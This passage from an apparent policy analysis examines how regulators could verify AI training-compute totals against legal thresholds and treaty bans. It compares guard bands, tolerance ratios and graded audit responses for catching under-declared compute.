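A twofold gap may soon represent slightly more time at the prevailing growth rate. Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, and on current trends they will reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and a doubling would take six and a half months, though developers could respond by using more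 chips.

The thresholds themselves are no more precise than this. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the European threshold every six months and allowing for twofold growth in between, so a regulator that followed their advice would deliberately accept a twofold drift. They also discuss an objection from Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. They respond by defending the use of compute to pick out the most advanced models, but don't try to derive either number.

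Training compute is also only a rough guide to capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A joint essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning and more time to process each question. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1-high scored 77 percent, though the extra training probably used less than a tenth of the original run's compute. A twofold error in the compute total looks minor next to effects of that size.

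The main reply is that the duties are all or nothing, so an error near the threshold cannot have a small effect. A fast-growing developer's next model will probably cross the threshold anyway, but the model with the wrong total stays outside the rules for as long as it is on the market, so the error does more than delay the duties by five or six months.

The growth rate also describes the largest training runs, which are now well above 10^25 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the European threshold. A small firm that trains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may stay near that scale for years, and a twofold error determines whether the duties apply to it at all.

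A limit chosen for rough reasons should still be applied strictly. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a crude proxy for danger, and 90 or 110 might have worked as well, but drivers still expect the police to measure everyone's speed in the same way. If two competitors each trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and one escaped the duties because its logs were poor, that would be unfair to the other, however rough the threshold.

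The argument from roughness is stronger as a guide to how much to spend on measurement. OIML advises weighing the cost of reducing uncertainty against the benefit of knowing the true value better. If a regulator compared the metered figure for each of the 100 evenly spread models directly with 10^25, it would put about 3.7 models on the wrong side by guessing utilisation (a standard deviation of 0.32), about one with chip counters (0.09), and about a third of one with near-perfect meters (0.03). Counters are therefore worth paying for, but perfecting them would change the duties of fewer than one model in a hundred.

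### What the two mistakes cost

If a regulator wrongly treats a model as above the threshold, its provider has to meet notification, evaluation, reporting and security requirements that were not meant for that model. Erben and colleagues expect a threshold that catches too many models to burden research institutions and smaller developers most. It would also use up the regulator's time. Erben and colleagues would like the rules to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but some aggressive projections put hundreds above 10^25 FLOP by 2026.

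This mistake is fairly easy to undo because the provider has a strong incentive to produce better records. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold can trigger precautionary measures, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

The opposite mistake, treating a model above 10^25 FLOP as below it, leaves the model without the required evaluations, incident reports and security. The Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, but it must first notice them, and the provider has no reason to help.

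The harm from a missed case depends on which threshold the developer has slipped under. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a fortieth of Grok 4's training compute, so it is unlikely to be among the most capable, although clever late-stage training could make it an exception. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used about a quarter. A missed case therefore probably matters more near the American thresholds than near the European one, where the harms of the two mistakes are closer than the phrase "systemic risk" suggests.

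### Where crossing the threshold is prohibited

Some proposed treaties would ban training above a set amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or restricting AI development, four of which set such a limit. One bans training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably destroy humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10^22. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and because setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

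Under this draft, a twofold error would seldom matter for today's well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would exceed the limit even if their totals were halved. The two most permissive proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, twice the 5 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 4, the largest known training run. A twofold error in that estimate would decide whether the run would have been legal.

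Missed violations and false accusations are both more serious under a ban than under a notification rule. A developer that crosses a notification threshold unnoticed can notify late, but one that crosses a prohibited limit already has a finished model, which it can copy. The ban's proposers think a missed violation could contribute to human extinction. A false accusation is also far more serious than an unnecessary letter, because the draft provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting a country's development work. The parties would need to allow a run to be stopped for checking on weak evidence, but require strong evidence before accusing anyone.

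A lower tier of oversight lets inspectors follow a run before it nears a ban. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, they would do so from 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the prohibited level. The two proposals that prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP also require licences from 10^25. The one that prohibits it above 10^25 has no lower tier of oversight, so correcting a wrong total could move a run straight from unregulated to prohibited.

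Scher and colleagues would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP at their theoretical peak, and five years at 40 percent utilisation. Inspectors can therefore rule out most violations at a small site by counting its chips, without estimating utilisation.

The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training creates a new source of error. Pre-training jobs mislabelled as fine-tuning would not change the total, but they could make the developer appear to have broken the post-training limit.

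At such low limits, whether a site has a meter at all may matter more than how accurate the meter is. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw around 10 megawatts, but that detection gets much worse below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month at 40 percent utilisation.

### Guard bands

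OIML's guide distinguishes the legal limit on the true value from the acceptance limit, which an inspector applies to the measured value. The guard band is the interval between the two limits. Moving the acceptance limit changes who bears the consequences of measurement error.

The guide defines the consumer's risk as the chance that a faulty item passes, which leaves the customer with a faulty part. The producer's risk is the chance that a sound item fails, which leaves the manufacturer unable to sell it. For a compute threshold, the public bears the consumer's risk that a model above the threshold goes unregulated, and the developer bears the producer's risk that a model below it attracts duties or an investigation.

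With no guard band, the regulator compares the metered figure directly with the threshold, which OIML calls simple acceptance or shared risk. For a figure at the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50 percent, so the parties usually agree on a maximum uncertainty first. In one example from OIML's guide, an instrument passes only if two standard uncertainties are at most a third of its permitted error.

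The Commission's guidelines work similarly. The provider compares its best estimate with 10^25, and that estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. A provider that estimates between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 can therefore meet the accuracy requirement even though its true total may be over the threshold.

Under guarded acceptance, the inspector sets an acceptance limit stricter than the legal limit. The international standard ISO 14253-1 does this by default with a guard band of two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance of passing a faulty item to at most 2.3 percent. Guarded rejection, the rule used for the speeding tickets, sets the acceptance limit looser than the legal limit.

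The table applies all three to the 100 evenly spread models, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in the metered figure and a guard band of 1.645 standard deviations.

| Where the regulator draws the line for M (illustrative) | Models over 10^25 treated as under | Models under 10^25 treated as over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 × 10^25 (guarded acceptance) | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| 1.00 × 10^25 (simple acceptance) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
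| 1.39 × 10^25 (guarded rejection) | 4.8 | 0.06 |

Each guard band nearly eliminates one mistake but quadruples the other. The total for both mistakes rises from 2.4 to almost 5, so a guard band makes sense only if one mistake is clearly worse than the other.

A regulator can set the line by comparing how bad a miss is with how bad a false alarm is. If a miss is r times as bad, the regulator should treat a model as over the threshold whenever the chance that it is over exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + r). If the regulator knows only the metered figure, the line is at the threshold itself when the two mistakes are equally bad, at 0.77 of the threshold when a miss is 10 times as bad, and at 0.54 when it is 1,000 times as bad. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who treated a miss as 1,000 times as bad would stop a run for checks once the meter read 5.4 × 10^23.

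OIML's example of a steroid test shows how to set a guard band with little data. Nandrolone is banned as a growth promoter in farm animals but occurs naturally in some of them, so the rules allow up to 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory tests its method on ten samples of known concentration and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. Because ten samples estimate the spread only roughly, it adds 1.83 standard deviations to the limit instead of 1.645, and treats a reading of 2.37 or more as suspect and runs a second test to confirm it. By the same method, a compute regulator that had estimated sigma as 0.20 from ten honest training runs would tolerate an M/D of 1.44 instead of 1.39.

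### Four rules and six pairs of figures

The comparison below assumes a sigma of 0.20 for M/D, the ratio of metered to declared compute. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the metered side, so the same figure can be used for M alone. The first rule, a fixed ratio, triggers scrutiny when M/D is above 1.3, the margin in the Commission's guidelines. The second, a multiple of sigma, triggers it when M/D is above 1.39, which is 1.645 sigma. Neither rule depends on where the thresholds are.

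The third rule, a guard band, compares the declared and metered figures only with the thresholds. It triggers scrutiny of a developer that declares less than a threshold if the metered figure is above 0.72 times that threshold.

The fourth rule scales the response to the size of the gap and what depends on it. If the conditions for more than one response are met, the regulator takes the strongest.

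| Response | When the regulator uses it |
|---|---|
| Audit | The declared figure is below a threshold, the metered figure is above it, and M/D is above 1.86 |
| Documents | The figures are on those two sides of a threshold but M/D is 1.86 or less; or M/D is above 1.86 and more than 10^25 FLOP is unexplained |
| Explanation | M/D is above 1.39 or below 0.72; or the declared figure is below a threshold and the metered figure is in the guard band beneath it |
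| None | All other cases |

The tolerance given earlier for a formal accusation at this sigma is a metered-to-declared ratio (M/D) of 1.86. An explanation is a letter from the developer. Documents would include the developer's recomputation records, scheduling logs and cloud invoices, and an audit would include rerunning parts of the training.

The six pairs are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold is 1 and the American one is 10.

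| Declared | Metered | M/D | Fixed ratio | Multiple of sigma | Guard band | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.38 | Flag | No flag | Flag | Documents |
| 0.99 | 1.9 | 1.92 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Audit |
| 3 | 6 | 2.00 | Flag | Flag | No flag | Documents |
| 9 | 12 | 1.33 | Flag | No flag | Flag | Documents |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 | Flag | Flag | No flag | Explanation |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | No flag | No flag | No flag | Explanation |

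The fixed ratio flags every pair with a gap in the suspicious direction, but gives the regulator no way to tell them apart. The developer that declared 0.2 against a metered 0.4, with no duties at stake, ranks above the one that declared 0.99 against 1.9. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. A tolerance of 2 would flag none of the six pairs, since the largest ratio, shared by two of them, is exactly 2. Even a tolerance of 1.3 would pass a developer that declared 0.95 against 1.2, although the threshold lies between the two figures.

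The multiple-of-sigma rule ignores gaps that measurement error could plausibly explain, which is fair to honest developers. But it fails to flag two of the three pairs in which the gap changes the developer's duties. For example, if a developer declares 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the meter shows 1.1 × 10^25, the ratio is 1.38, just under the tolerance of 1.39. Taken alone, that metered figure implies a 68 percent chance that the true total is over the European threshold, which is too low to justify a penalty but more than enough to justify questioning the developer.

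The guard band catches all three of those pairs but misses 3 against 6, where the unexplained compute is three times the European threshold and could have trained a second, undeclared model. It also triggers scrutiny of honest developers whose figures agree. A developer with a true and declared total of 0.8 would have a metered figure in or above the band about 70 percent of the time. To avoid scrutiny, developers would have to stay below about 0.72, so the rule would in practice lower the threshold. A tolerance for M/D, by contrast, raises it for anyone willing to under-declare.

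The guard band also flags different pairs depending on who applies it. The Commission has no interest in whether 9 × 10^25 FLOP is really 12 × 10^25, since both are far above its 10^25 threshold. California would care about that pair but not the first two, because its threshold is 10^26.

The rules also behave differently as the evidence gets worse, meaning as sigma grows. The table shows how many of the six pairs each rule flags at each sigma.

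| Sigma | Fixed ratio of 1.3 | Multiple of sigma | Guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.32 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

A rule based on a multiple of sigma gives a developer with bad records a wider tolerance, and at a sigma of 0.50 the developer could declare half its compute without triggering scrutiny. With a guard band, bad records widen the range that triggers scrutiny, so developers near a threshold benefit from keeping good ones. A regulator that prefers the multiple of sigma can stop rewarding bad records by fixing sigma in advance for each kind of evidence, as nuclear inspectors do for each kind of plant.

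Of the four rules, only the graded response is triggered by the last pair, in which the developer declared 1.2 and the meter showed 0.8. The developer may have counted exempt work, as the Commission allows, or the logs may be missing some chips, in which case the meter could be reading low for other developers too. Under-reporting is not a concern because the developer has already accepted the duties. If it later cited the logs to escape them, the regulator could refuse under guarded acceptance, because 0.8 is above 0.72, the cutoff for showing with 95 percent confidence that the total is below the threshold.

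This rule is burdensome and complex. It produces a response to all six pairs, and about 10 percent of honest developers far from any threshold would receive a letter. An honest developer with a true total of 0.95 would have to produce documents about 40 percent of the time, because its metered figure would often exceed 1. The rule also has more cut-offs to argue over than the other three, and a developer that has seen M can still declare a figure just inside one of them. With a metered figure of 1.8, it could declare 0.98 and face a request for documents instead of an audit. The random checks described earlier would help to close that loophole.

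The regulator also needs the power to take each step. Erben and colleagues point to Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission request documents and information. That covers the first two responses. To check the compute directly, the regulator or a third party trusted by both sides would need access to the hardware.

None of the four rules would catch a developer that declared 0.9 against a metered 0.7 when the true total was 1.1 and the missing 0.4 ran on rented chips whose logs never reached the regulator. The M/D of 0.78 is within the normal range, and the metered figure is just below the guard band. The regulator would need the cloud company's records to find the missing compute.
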